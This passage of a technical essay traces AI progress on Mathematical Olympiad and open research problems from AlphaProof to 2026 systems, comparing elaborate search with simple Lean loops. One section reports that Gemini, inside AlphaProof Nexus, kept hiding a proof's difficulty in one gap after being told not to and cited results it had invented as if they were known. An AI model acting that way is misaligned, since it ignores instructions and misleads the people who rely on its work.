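The task is to find the largest number of different values that f(r) + f(−r) can take for any such function. If f(x) = x, the sum is always 0, so it takes only one value. Some functions give two values, and none gives more, so the answer is 2. To reject 3, AlphaProof would have to prove that no such function gives three values, which is the hardest part of the problem. This is probably why it eliminated so few wrong answers in ten minutes.

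The long computing time weakens the comparison with medallists. In Wieser's *IMO results from Google DeepMind* (2024), a discussion among Lean users, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked whether a system could claim a silver medal after taking three days on a problem. He noted that students would also solve more problems if they had three days. He still considered the result a large advance on earlier systems, which typically solved only a few of the easiest Olympiad problems.

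As with AlphaGo, the first public result was already at a high level, so it gives no starting date for a crossing time.

### What the proofs were like

Lemmata's blog post *alphaproof and the imo* compares AlphaProof's solutions with human ones. The key to Problem 2 is to consider remainders after division by ab + 1. AlphaProof found this trick, and its proof closely resembles one of the official solutions. The blogger also gave the problem to two general reasoning models, OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which failed in about a dozen attempts. With a hint about ab + 1, o4-mini produced a valid informal proof. AlphaProof's main advantage on this problem may therefore have been that it could try many ideas and detect when one worked.

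Its proof of Problem 6 was less like a human one. People usually begin by proving general properties of the function, such as that it never gives the same value twice. AlphaProof instead applied the two equations repeatedly and worked through a long list of cases. The blogger finds this disappointing as mathematics but suggests that such a deep problem may suit tree search.

The two unsolved problems seem to need a different kind of thinking. In Problem 5, a snail must cross a grid of hidden monsters, and the solver must find a strategy that always succeeds within a certain number of attempts. A strategy is intuitive to people but awkward to define in Lean, and the experts failed to translate the problem on the first day. Problem 3 concerns a sequence whose terms are counts of earlier terms. Human solvers typically invent a diagram to keep track of it, but AlphaProof had no comparable way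 to organise the information.

Solving a problem in one run also doesn't guarantee that AlphaProof will solve it in another. In Wieser's *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (2025), a reader asked why one figure in the *Nature* paper marks the 2024 Problem 2 as unsolved when another shows AlphaProof's proof of it. Nobody answered, but the first figure may show a later test in which AlphaProof didn't find the proof again.

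### AlphaGeometry 2

AlphaGeometry 2 earned seven of the 28 points with a different method, which combines a language model with a symbolic engine, a program that derives facts about a diagram from fixed rules of geometry. When the engine can't finish a proof, the language model suggests an extra point or line and the engine tries again. Google DeepMind reports that for Problem 4 the system added a point that formed a right angle with two corners of the triangle, which created the pairs of similar triangles that the proof needed.

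*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Le and Luong, 2025) reports that the system solves 84 per cent of the Olympiad's geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, compared with 54 per cent for the first AlphaGeometry. The new version has a better language model, a faster engine and several search trees that share results. Its formal language can express 88 per cent of the problems, up from 66 per cent.

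That wider coverage may account for more than half of the improvement. The old system solved about 82 per cent of the problems it could express. At the same success rate, expanding coverage to 88 per cent would have raised the total from 54 to about 72 per cent. This assumes the newly covered problems were no harder than the others.

The language model's suggestions may also matter less than they seem. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) describes a system that added points at random and solved 25 of 30 Olympiad problems, a result comparable to the first AlphaGeometry's. With hand-made rules for choosing the points, it solved 28. The comparison doesn't include AlphaGeometry 2, but it suggests that a good engine can solve many geometry problems without a language model.

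AlphaGeometry 2's language model uses Gemini's design, but DeepMind trained it from scratch on synthetic geometry problems. It is therefore closer to a specialist system than to a hybrid, and AlphaProof's 21 points are the better measure of what a hybrid achieved in 2024.

### What came from AlphaZero and what came from people

| Part of AlphaProof | Main source |
|---|---|
| Network with a policy and a value | AlphaZero |
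| Tree search | AlphaZero, with changes for text and split goals |
| Training on the search's own results | AlphaZero |
| Basic knowledge of mathematics and code | Human text |
| First examples of proof steps | Human proofs in Mathlib |
| Practice problems | Human problems and Gemini's translations |
| Variants for test-time training | Mostly Gemini, with human problem-solving methods as a guide |
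| Possible answers to contest problems | Gemini |

The style of AlphaProof's proofs suggests that practice changed the network a great deal. In the discussion that Wieser opened, the mathematician Floris van Doorn noticed that the proof of Problem 2 starts with induction on the number 12, written as 10 + 2. The substantive argument is all in the first case. Kim Morrison, another participant, took such oddities as a sign that AlphaProof was more like AlphaZero playing against Lean than Gemini reading human proofs.

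But strange code doesn't show that the mathematical ideas owed little to people. The central idea in that proof matches an official solution. DeepMind could measure the value of human games by training AlphaGo Zero without them, but Hubert and colleagues report no version of AlphaProof that starts without human text. Such a version would still need a source of problems.

This dependence on human material makes AlphaZero's training times a poor guide to how quickly a similar system could be built for another subject. AlphaZero could begin practising chess as soon as it had the rules, but before AlphaProof could begin, people had to build Mathlib and collect a million problems, and the team had to train a model to translate them.

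### The limits of the method

Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that the special training probably costs too much for most academic groups, and that spending days on each hard problem is inefficient. They also point out that competition problems draw on a fixed stock of mathematical concepts. Research mathematicians often need to invent new concepts, and AlphaProof has not been shown to do this.

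One expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain saw no sign that AI would overcome this last limit in the short or even medium term. Castelvecchi (2026) reported in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* that by May 2026 mathematicians had begun to see glimpses of original thought in AI solutions to research problems. Solving an open problem doesn't necessarily require a new theory, so the limit may still apply. But AI moved beyond competition mathematics sooner than the expert's comments suggested.

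## The Mathematical Olympiad from 2024 to 2026: hybrids and general models

AlphaProof, a language model trained by AlphaZero's method, spent days on Olympiad problems that contestants solve in hours, and people had to translate the problems into Lean first. In 2025 two systems scored higher within the contest's time limit and without Lean. In 2026 several systems solved the whole exam. Hybrids and general reasoning models have now attempted the same six problems in the same years, so both can be compared with the same human contestants.

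### 2025: gold-medal scores in ordinary prose

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that its model had scored 35 points out of 42, with full marks on five problems and no points on the sixth. The models wrote proofs in ordinary language and kept to the contest's time limit.

Only Google's score is official. Former Olympiad medallists graded the proofs from OpenAI's experimental model, while the Olympiad itself certified the score of Google's Gemini Deep Think (Liu 2026, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*). The Olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed Google's 35 points and said that graders found most of the proofs easy to follow (Dawn 2025). The Express Tribune reports that 2025 was the first year in which the competition officially coordinated with AI developers. The difference in grading probably matters little, because graders are more likely to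 agree on a complete proof than on how much credit a partial one deserves.

OpenAI's model was a general reasoning model. Gemini Deep Think is harder to classify, because its specialised training makes it a hybrid under the definition used here, but it had no exact checker. According to Google, quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, the model explores several solutions at once and had extra training on theorem-proving data. Google also gave it good solutions to earlier problems and general hints on Olympiad questions. The programmer Simon Willison found the 2025 result much more impressive than AlphaProof's, because a single model had worked within the time limit and nobody had translated the problems first.

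The research group Epoch AI was less surprised. Its article *We didn't learn much from the IMO* points out that some models already on sale did fairly well on the same problems. In March 2025, when no model did well at first on the USA's national olympiad, the article's author had already judged that small improvements would be enough for some of the harder problems. Later work supports this view. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (Ju, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which publicly available models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, checked and revised their own proofs. It solved five of the six problems from 2025, whereas Grok 4 had scored 11.9 per cent, or five points, without such help. Part of the jump to gold therefore came from better ways of using existing models.

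### Aristotle: tree search with informal reasoning

Aristotle, a hybrid from the company Harmonic, also solved five problems in 2025, but a program checked all of its proofs. The system has three parts, according to *Aristotle* (Harmonic Team, 2025).

The first part is a tree search over Lean proofs, much like AlphaProof's. It tries to fill the gaps in a Lean file. One large language model supplies both the policy and the value. To estimate how likely a step is, the system samples several steps and counts those that have the same effect. If six of ten samples simplify an equation in the same way, that step gets a probability of 0.6, even if the samples are worded differently.

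Unlike AlphaProof's network, Aristotle's model can reason in text before it proposes a step. It also writes comments in the Lean code, which it can reread later in the proof. Early in training, the team forced it to write these comments. Later it wrote them without being forced, although training rewarded only finding proofs. The team takes this as evidence that informal reasoning helps the search.

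The second part plans the proof in ordinary language, in five steps:

1. The model writes an informal proof of the whole problem.
2. It divides the proof into lemmas, which are smaller claims that lead to the result.
3. It translates the statements of the lemmas into Lean and corrects them when Lean reports errors.
4. The tree search tries to prove each lemma and then the original problem.
5. If the problem remains unproved, the model keeps the lemmas that worked, adds new ones and tries again.

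This division of labour can repair mistakes. In one informal proof for Problem 4, the model wrote that a sequence of positive whole numbers became strictly decreasing and would eventually stay constant. This is impossible, because each term of a strictly decreasing sequence is smaller than the one before. The proof mixed up several meanings of "decreasing". The model's Lean version kept the main idea and fixed the error.

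The third part solves geometry problems outside Lean. It resembles AlphaGeometry, but its rule-based engine is up to 500 times as fast.

Aristotle's conditions differed from those of the prose systems. People translated the problem statements into Lean by hand. Harmonic used a model with more than 200 billion parameters, about 70 times as many as AlphaProof's, and ran many copies of the planning process in parallel. It also retrained the model on its own attempts at the problem and its lemmas, whereas AlphaProof had practised on variants written by Gemini. Harmonic counted a problem as solved when a program accepted the complete proof. That criterion includes no time limit, so Aristotle's speed can't be compared with that of the prose systems.

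In return, nobody had to judge whether the proofs were valid. Harmonic argues that checking a complicated prose proof can be almost as hard for a person as writing one.

Harmonic reports that Seed-Prover, a system from the Chinese company ByteDance, also reached a gold-medal score with formal proofs. Seed-Prover writes a whole proof and revises it until Lean accepts it, so the result doesn't show that Aristotle needed tree search. Harmonic adds that step-by-step and whole-proof systems had traded the lead on other theorem-proving tests over the previous two years. By 2025, the method that AlphaProof took from the game systems was one of several that led to the same score.

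### 2026: an official gold and claims of full marks

The 2026 exam took place in Shanghai on 15 and 16 July (Australian Maths Trust, *Australia's brightest young mathematicians compete on the world stage in Shanghai*, 2026). The chip company NVIDIA officially entered a system, and Olympiad graders gave it 30 points, one above the gold-medal threshold. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues explain how the system worked in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026).

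NVIDIA started from its general model Nemotron 3 Ultra and trained two further versions on mathematical proofs. Together, the three wrote 384 attempts at each problem. The two specialised versions then each judged every attempt eight times, for a total of more than 6,000 judgements per problem in the first round. The system accepted a proof only if it received full marks in all sixteen judgements. If no proof passed, the models revised the best ones, for up to eight rounds. The system is a hybrid because it combines a pretrained model with specialised training and search, but it worked entirely in prose and had no exact checker.

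It found its four complete solutions within 76 minutes. It received one point each for Problems 3 and 6, which brought its total to 30, but its own judgements had implied about 32. A separate panel of language models made the same mistake when it marked the proofs afterwards. An exact checker would avoid this mistake, but Moshkov and colleagues conclude that consulting more language models would probably not have helped, because the models miss the same errors.

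*AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, a report by the news agency AFP in The Standard, says that two other companies, China's Huawei and Xiaohongshu, each announced full marks. Developers received the problems after the contestants had finished and had to submit their solutions within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said that the Olympiad's organisers graded its solutions and that no language model had previously achieved a perfect score under official judging. The report quotes no confirmation from the organisers, so its only evidence for the two scores is the companies' own statements.

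The same report describes an informal test by Deedy Das, an investor, who gave the problems to systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI. He said all four scored 42.

A more careful test gave mixed results. The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes runs with five models on the 2026 problems, in which a proof missing an essential step earned nothing. A different language model checked each proof, and three former Olympiad medallists reviewed the checks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved every problem both in Anthropic's own coding program and in AutoFyn, a program that lets a model work on a task for a long time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored two points higher in AutoFyn than in OpenAI's coding program, so it averaged at most 40 in the latter. The open model GLM 5.2 rose from 20.7 points to 32.0 in AutoFyn, enough to pass the gold threshold, with no change to the model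 itself. The weaker models did not solve Problem 3 in any of their eighteen runs.

### All six problems in Lean

GPT-5.6 Sol did better with an exact checker. Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *h1*, ran it in a simple loop in which it wrote Lean, read the errors and tried again. It proved all six problems, with one run for each. OpenAI had launched the model on 9 July, six days before the exam began, so the problems could not have been in its training data, and the loop gave it no access to web search.

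Moalla and colleagues compare this result with those of other systems that proved all six problems in Lean. Axiom Math's automatic prover, AxiomProver, had already solved all twelve problems of the 2025 Putnam contest, eight of them within the exam time, according to Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026). Humanfia is another fairly simple loop.

| System | Cost per problem | Total time for six problems |
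|---|---|---|
| AxiomProver | Not reported | 25 hours |
| h1 with Gemini 3.1 Pro | $54.37 | 33 hours |
| Humanfia with GPT-5.6 Sol | $21.23 | 8 hours |
| h1 with GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 turns between summaries | $8.33 | 4¾ hours |
| h1 with GPT-5.6 Sol, 200 turns between summaries | $8.07 | 2⅔ hours |

At these rates, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the exam for about $50 in less than the nine hours contestants get. Its conditions were still easier than theirs in one respect, because Axiom had already translated the problems into Lean.

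*Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) describes a more elaborate hybrid, with separate stages for solving, reviewing and verifying, that also proved all six of Axiom's statements, mainly with GPT-5.6. Another such hybrid, *Magenta* (2026), adds a final judge after Lean. Lean can confirm that a formal proof is valid, but the formal version may leave out part of the original problem or of the informal solution. The judge compares the formal version with both and rejects the solution if something important is missing.

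By 2026 the distinction between hybrids and general models was less clear. GPT-5.6 Sol is a general reasoning model, but it becomes part of a hybrid when connected to Lean. It wrote Lean proofs with no further training for the task, whereas AlphaProof's network needed special training to write them.

### Where the systems rank among contestants

| Year | System | Result | Who or what checked it | Comparison with contestants |
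|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 points | Two mathematicians | One point below gold, which 58 of 609 won |
| 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | 35 points | Former medallists | Level with the gold threshold |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | 35 points | The Olympiad | Level with the gold threshold |
| 2025 | Aristotle | 5 problems solved | Lean and a geometry program | Equivalent to the gold threshold |
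| 2026 | NVIDIA's system | 30 points | The Olympiad | One point above the gold threshold |
| 2026 | Huawei's and Xiaohongshu's models | 42 points each | The Olympiad, according to Xiaohongshu | Level with the 7 perfect scores among 666 |
| 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol in h1 | 6 problems solved | Lean | Equivalent to a perfect score |

About 10 per cent of contestants won gold in 2025, and the five with perfect scores were still ahead of every AI system. In 2026 a perfect score put a system level with the top 1 per cent of contestants. Two of the seven students with perfect scores that year were on the American team, according to MAA's *Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO* (2026).

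Points from different years aren't equivalent, because the exam's difficulty varies. The gold threshold was 29 in 2024, 35 in 2025 and 29 in 2026, so NVIDIA's 30 points in 2026 would have been five short of gold in 2025. For the same reason, the best AI scores of 28, 35 and 42 don't reliably show steady progress of one problem a year.

The Olympiad also covers only the top of the human range in competition mathematics. The bronze threshold in 2026 appears to have been 16 points, since the New Zealand Mathematical Olympiad Committee's *2026 IMO Results* (2026) lists a bronze medal for 16 points and none for 15. Even among students below that mark, many had earned places on their national teams.

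### The crossing time

Measuring a larger part of the range requires starting the timing at easier problems. Ju and colleagues trace the earlier stages for language models. GPT-3, from 2020, struggled with basic arithmetic. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 92 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. o1, which OpenAI first showed in September 2024, did well on the AIME, an American contest for strong school students.

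The lower point of the crossing could be GPT-4's success on word problems or o1's success on contest problems. The upper point could be the first gold-medal scores or the first reported perfect scores.

| Lower point | To a gold-medal score, July 2025 | To full marks, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| School word problems, March 2023 | 28 months | 40 months |
| AIME problems, September 2024 | 10 months | 22 months |

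Reaching full marks therefore took either about three years and four months or just under two years. The longer figure comes closer to covering the whole human range, since a person who can solve school word problems but no contest problems is a beginner in competition mathematics. Even counting from GPT-3, which had not reached that level, the crossing took only about six years. Programs took more than thirty years to cross the human range in Go and about fifty in chess.

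The 22 months look similar to AlphaGo's 19, but they cover a larger part of the human range. AlphaGo's period began when it beat a professional, while many students who do well on the AIME would solve few Olympiad problems.

These dates are for general language models. If hybrids count too, AI had probably passed the AIME level before September 2024, because AlphaProof had already earned its silver-medal score that July, and the 22-month figure would be too short. Hybrids took two years, from July 2024 to July 2026, to go from that score to proving every problem on an exam. General models started behind them and also reached full marks in July 2026.

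AI's progress in mathematics drew on language models that companies had built to write, program and answer questions. People paid for these uses long before the models could solve Olympiad problems. The early Go programmers had no comparable source of money or computing power.

### A scale that stops at 42 points

A perfect score shows that a system has matched the best contestants on one exam, but not whether it has surpassed them. Suppose one system has a 99 per cent chance of solving any Olympiad problem and another has a 99.99 per cent chance. The first fails a hundred times as often, but it would still score a perfect 42 on about 94 exams in 100, and the second would do so on nearly all of them. Because the exam is held once a year, it would take many years of results to tell the two systems apart.

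Elo ratings have no such ceiling. In Go, a program that beat every human could play a stronger program, and the results measured the gap between them. AlphaGo Zero was rated more than 1,400 points above the version that beat Lee Sedol. If DeepMind had tested both on six Go problems that top professionals can solve, both might have got full marks, which would have hidden the gap. AlphaGo Zero also won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, the version that Grace credits with beating Ke Jie. That result let Grace date the crossing in Go with some confidence, and no Olympiad result provides similar evidence.

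Olympiad contestants must also be under 20, whereas Ke Jie was the highest-ranked Go player of any age. An experienced mathematician who trained for the contest might do better, or at least work faster, but the record includes no such person. AI systems therefore matched the best contestants in July 2026, but not necessarily the best humans.

Time and cost can distinguish some systems with the same score. In h1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol both proved all six problems, but Gemini cost about six and a half times as much. Lower cost is a useful sign of progress, but it depends on what companies charge and doesn't show which model could solve a harder problem.

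Switching to another contest doesn't make the strongest systems much easier to rank either. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* also reports 30 out of 30 on the 2026 physics Olympiad and 600 out of 600 on the informatics Olympiad that year. Exams written for students are now too easy to separate the strongest systems, which can still be ranked on problems that no mathematician has solved.

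## Open mathematics problems in 2026: elaborate search against a simple loop

In 2026 researchers gave the same unsolved problems to elaborate search systems and to language models in simple loops. This comparison tests fairly directly what search adds to a hybrid. In Go, search added at least 500 Elo points to AlphaGo's network and 2,130 to AlphaGo Zero's. In mathematics, Google DeepMind's hybrid AlphaProof Nexus solved every problem in one test even after its makers removed most of its search. Two later studies found that simple loops usually did at least as well as elaborate systems, with one notable exception among the hardest problems.

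### How AlphaProof Nexus works

Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, explain that AlphaProof Nexus starts from a Lean file with a theorem and a placeholder where the proof should be. Lean treats the placeholder as a gap and checks everything around it, so the system can test an unfinished proof. The researchers call a file with gaps a sketch. The system keeps a shared population of sketches and improves them in five steps:

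1. A control program picks one sketch to revise and two others as inspiration. It sometimes adds an instruction, for example to try a completely new approach.
2. Gemini 3.1 Pro revises the sketch with up to 90 edits, and Lean reports any errors after each one.
3. During this work, Gemini can call AlphaProof up to five times to fill gaps. AlphaProof returns a proof, a disproof or a failure.
4. AlphaProof tries any gaps that remain, and the sketch joins the population. The system stores AlphaProof's results so that other sketches can reuse them.
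5. A cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, ranks seven sketches at a time by how promising they look, and the system turns the rankings into Elo ratings.

Ten copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro work in parallel until one produces a sketch without gaps. AlphaProof uses only its tree search here, typically with 400 passes per gap. It does not do the extra training on variants that it used at the 2024 Olympiad.

The ratings help to decide which sketch Gemini revises next. The control program keeps the 64 sketches with the highest ratings, converts each rating to a number q between 0 and 1, and picks the sketch with the largest value of

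q + 0.2 · √(total visits) / (1 + visits).

This is AlphaGo's rule for choosing moves, with the policy left out. "Visits" counts how often the program has picked a sketch. Suppose it has made 100 picks. A sketch with a q of 0.9 and 19 visits scores 0.9 + 0.2 × 10 / 20 = 1.0. A sketch with a q of 0.6 and only three visits scores 1.1, so the program picks it over the first. A sketch with no visits gets a bonus of 2, which puts it ahead of both even if its q is 0.

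The Elo ratings are much less reliable than those in Go, which come from games with definite winners. A lead of 400 points means that Gemini Flash would probably pick the higher-rated sketch ten times out of eleven, but it can be wrong. Only Lean's check is exact, and it applies to the finished proof, so the population search depends on a learned judgement of unfinished work, which was also the weak point of tree search in ordinary text reasoning.

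One of the problems, Erdős 125, shows how the parts work together. It involves two sets of numbers. The first contains 0 and all sums of different powers of 3, so it begins 0, 1, 3, 4, 9, 10. The second is built the same way from powers of 4 and begins 0, 1, 4, 5, 16, 17. The problem is whether adding each number in the first set to each number in the second always produces at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to N, however large N becomes. Gemini guessed that it doesn't and wrote a proof sketch with four gaps. AlphaProof filled three, but the fourth contained most of the difficulty. Gemini split it into smaller claims, including that some powers of 3 are very close, in proportion, to powers of 4. AlphaProof then proved everything that was left.

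### What AlphaProof Nexus solved

An online catalogue lists more than 1,200 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators. Volunteers had written some of them in Lean, and DeepMind ran the full system on all 353 Lean statements available in early February 2026. The system solved nine, or 2.5 per cent, for a few hundred dollars each, excluding what DeepMind spent on the other 344.

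Two of the nine questions had been open since 1970, and the answer to one implies the answer to the other. The nine also come from only seven numbered problems, so they are not entirely separate achievements.

DeepMind also tried conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). One concerns a sequence that begins 4, 16, 63, 249, 984. Each new term is the square of the last one divided by the one before, rounded. The conjecture is that a simpler rule gives the same numbers from the fifth term on: multiply the last term by 4, subtract the term three places back and add the term four places back. For the fifth term, this gives 4 × 249 − 16 + 4 = 984. The conjecture needs a proof because a computer can check millions of terms but not all of them.

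Gemini selected 500 of 2,649 conjectures, leaving out trivial and famous ones, and translated the 500 into Lean. DeepMind dropped eight for technical reasons. AlphaProof Nexus proved 44 of the remaining 492, or 9 per cent. Separately, it settled a question in algebraic geometry that had been open for about fifteen years.

The failures suggest that the ratings did not always guide the search well. Tsoukalas and colleagues examined the highest-rated sketches for a sample of unsolved problems. Gemini had often put the whole difficulty into a single gap that merely reworded the theorem, and it kept doing this when told not to. Other sketches relied on results that Gemini had invented but presented as known. Gemini Flash had been instructed to penalise gaps that hid the main idea, yet sketches with such gaps received the highest ratings. They may have been the best of a poor selection, but a high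 rating did not guarantee progress.

### Removing the search

Tsoukalas and colleagues then tested reduced versions of the system on the nine Erdős problems it had solved. The basic version is a simple loop in which copies of Gemini edit the file, read Lean's errors and leave notes for their next session. The copies share no sketches, get no ratings and can't call AlphaProof. Of the two other versions, one adds AlphaProof and the other adds the shared population of sketches with its ratings.

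The table gives the success rates with ten copies of Gemini working on each problem. The last column is the average for all nine problems.

| Version | Erdős 125 | Erdős 138 | Erdős 152 | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10% | 100% | 80% | 88% |
| Basic with AlphaProof | 20% | 100% | 80% | 89% |
| Basic with shared population | 0% | 50% | 30% | 69% |
| Full system | 50% | 100% | 10% | 80% |

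The basic version solved all nine problems at least once and had a higher average success rate than the full system. The population of sketches seems to have hurt more often than it helped, perhaps because it led the copies of Gemini to pursue the same unpromising approach. But on Erdős 125, the full system succeeded in five of ten tries and the basic version in only one. Each problem's success rate comes from only ten tries, so small differences mean little.

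Costs were also mixed. On Erdős 125 and 138, the full system found proofs at between a fifth and a half of the basic version's cost. On the other problems, it cost roughly twice as much. These figures exclude AlphaProof's computing costs, which DeepMind puts at about $60 per problem.

DeepMind picked the nine problems because the full system had already solved them, so the selection favours the full system. The test couldn't identify problems that the basic version might solve but the full system can't.

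Changing the language model made a much bigger difference than removing the search. With either of two smaller Gemini models, the basic version solved none of the nine problems in 100 attempts per problem. Adding AlphaProof to one of those models didn't help, and AlphaProof alone solved none either.

The basic version still searches in a loose sense. Gemini tries an idea, reads Lean's errors and revises its approach, sometimes for many hours. DeepMind removed only the structure imposed on this process. AlphaGo's network without search had to choose a move immediately, so a closer equivalent to it would be a single proof written without feedback from Lean.

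DeepMind chose the elaborate design because simple loops had performed poorly on competition problems when the project began. Tsoukalas and colleagues attribute the basic version's success to better language models and to Lean's feedback. They expect the full system's remaining advantage to shrink as the models improve.

### The same 492 conjectures without the elaborate search

In August 2026 Epoch AI published results for plain language models on the same OEIS conjectures. In *OEIS OPEN*, Adamczewski (2026) gave each model a command line, a text editor and a tool for checking its remaining budget. The models could use Lean and standard mathematical software but had no internet access. Each had one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture and could spend up to $50.

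| System | Conjectures resolved | Average cost per resolved conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof Nexus | 9% | About $10 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22% | $9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 26% | $6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30% | $10 |

Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 conjectures, more than three times as many as AlphaProof Nexus, at a similar cost per conjecture. But AlphaProof Nexus used Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is two months older than GPT-5.5 and three months older than Claude Opus 4.8, the two best-scoring models. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of removing the elaborate search with the effect of using a better model.

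Adamczewski's results for still newer models give a rough idea of how much models improve in a few months. On a random sample of 100 conjectures, with up to $200 for each, Claude Fable 5 resolved 44 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 43 per cent, only a few points more than the previous generation. The step from Gemini 3.1 Pro may have been larger, but if it was about the same size, it would explain only a small part of the gap between 9 and 30 per cent.

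The two counts also differed in how they handled translation errors. People at DeepMind checked that the 44 conjectures were correctly translated into Lean, whereas Adamczewski used the translations as they were. A mistranslated conjecture is often easier to settle, so some of the 147 may not be real solutions, but about a hundred would have to be mistranslations to eliminate the lead.

Adamczewski also varied the program around the models. One version let a model delegate work to other copies, keep a lasting memory and write a to-do list. Another gave it 476,000 mathematics papers. Neither improved the scores on the 100-conjecture sample. These tests kept the model the same, so model age can't explain the result, but these additions are very different from a search that keeps a rated population of proofs and uses AlphaProof.

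The share of conjectures resolved rose by around ten percentage points with each tenfold increase in the budget and showed no clear sign of levelling off at $200.

These successes are weaker evidence about research mathematics than the word "open" suggests, because most of the conjectures have probably received little attention from mathematicians. One person proposed 37 per cent of the conjectures, and for 47 per cent of them the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence has no links or references.

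### h1 and Goedel-Architect with the same model

h1, the simple loop that proved all six problems of the 2026 Olympiad, allows a cleaner comparison. In their paper of October 2026, Moalla and colleagues ran it with the same language models as several elaborate systems, so that any difference should come from the program around the model.

In h1 the model works on one Lean file. After every edit, Lean returns the errors and the goals still to prove. The model can also search Mathlib, look up definitions and try out fragments of a proof. When it submits the file, or after a set number of turns, a separate program checks the proof against the original statement. If the check fails, a language model condenses the session into notes on what worked and what didn't, and the next session starts from the file and the notes. This continues until the checker accepts a proof or the budget runs out. One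 successful attempt went through 1,123 rounds of notes.

Many of the instructions are meant to keep the model working. The model that writes the notes must not repeat any claim that a problem is impossible, because the model in the next session might take it as fact. The instructions also include the story of George Dantzig, who as a student solved two open problems in statistics because he mistook them for homework. On six Erdős problems, one attempt with the full instructions did better than six attempts with one-line instructions.

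Moalla and colleagues compared h1 with Goedel-Architect on PutnamBench, a set of 672 Putnam problems in Lean. *Goedel-Architect* (Chung, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a search organised around a blueprint, a map of the lemmas a theorem needs and how they depend on each other. Separate runs of the model try to prove the lemmas in parallel, and each run is given only the results its lemma may use. If a run fails, the model reports whether the lemma looks false or just too hard. The system then corrects false lemmas, breaks up hard ones and tries again, up to sixteen times. The first blueprints solved 200 problems, and the revisions raised the total to 508.

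Both systems used the open model DeepSeek V4 Flash.

| System | Problems solved, out of 672 | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Architect, one attempt | 508 | $0.44 |
| h1, small budget | 508 | $0.46 |
| Goedel-Architect, four attempts guided by informal proofs | 597 | $1.47 |
| h1, larger budget | 598 | $1.08 |

The scores are effectively equal at both budgets. h1's lower cost in the last row is uncertain, because Moalla and colleagues ran DeepSeek on their own machines and estimated what its provider would have charged. The models in that row are also not perfectly matched, since the stronger DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote some of Goedel-Architect's informal proofs. The Putnam problems are public, so the model may have seen solutions in training. Moalla and colleagues acknowledge that this could hide some of the benefit of a more elaborate system.

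Not every simple loop works this well. AxProverBase, an earlier one, rewrites the whole proof after each round of errors. When both systems used the same small Gemini model and a budget of $20 per problem, AxProverBase solved 18 of 100 Putnam problems and h1 solved 69. Without its tools for searching Mathlib and testing fragments, h1 solved 49.

Comparison with a weak loop can make elaborate search look more useful than it is. A simpler setup that Chung and colleagues tested with DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 54.5 per cent of a 200-problem sample in up to 32 attempts per problem. The blueprint search's 75.6 per cent looks like a large gain over that, but h1 solved 89 per cent of the full set in one long attempt per problem, without a blueprint.

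### Five Erdős problems and a sixth

Moalla and colleagues also ran h1 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model inside AlphaProof Nexus, on six of the nine Erdős problems. They compared costs on the five that the basic version, the full system and h1 had each solved at least once.

| System | Success rate | Average cost of a success |
|---|---|---|
| h1, one attempt | 82.5% | $121 |
| Basic AlphaProof Nexus, three attempts | 75.4% | $191 |
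| Full AlphaProof Nexus, one attempt | 76% | $317 |

These rates correspond to 66 successes in 80 attempts for h1 (sixteen per problem) and 38 in 50 for the full system (ten per problem). That gap could easily arise by chance. The difference in cost is more striking, although costs vary widely between runs. The cost figures exclude searches that never found a proof. When Moalla and colleagues included h1's failures, its average cost rose to $138.

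One long attempt was also cheaper than several separate ones. With three attempts per problem, h1 cost $202 on average, including failures, to reach at least the same success rate. At larger budgets, however, repeated attempts had higher success rates.

The full system had its clearest advantage on the sixth problem, Erdős 125. All sixteen of h1's attempts ended when Lean ran out of time. The researchers left this problem out of the cost comparison because h1 had no successes from which to calculate an average cost per success. In such a small sample, that exclusion matters a great deal. With Erdős 125 included, h1's success rate would be 69 per cent and the full system's about 72 per cent.

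The basic version of AlphaProof Nexus is also a simple loop, and it proved Erdős 125 once in ten tries, so the timeouts don't show that the problem requires elaborate search. h1 might prove it too if it handled slow Lean checks better. For now, the full system is the only one of the three that solves this problem at all regularly.

### The "bitter lesson" and the case for structure

Both Adamczewski and Moalla and colleagues connect their results with the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's 2019 argument that general methods which exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods built around human knowledge of a subject. For mathematics, this suggests giving a strong model good tools and plenty of time instead of prescribing how it should divide up a proof.

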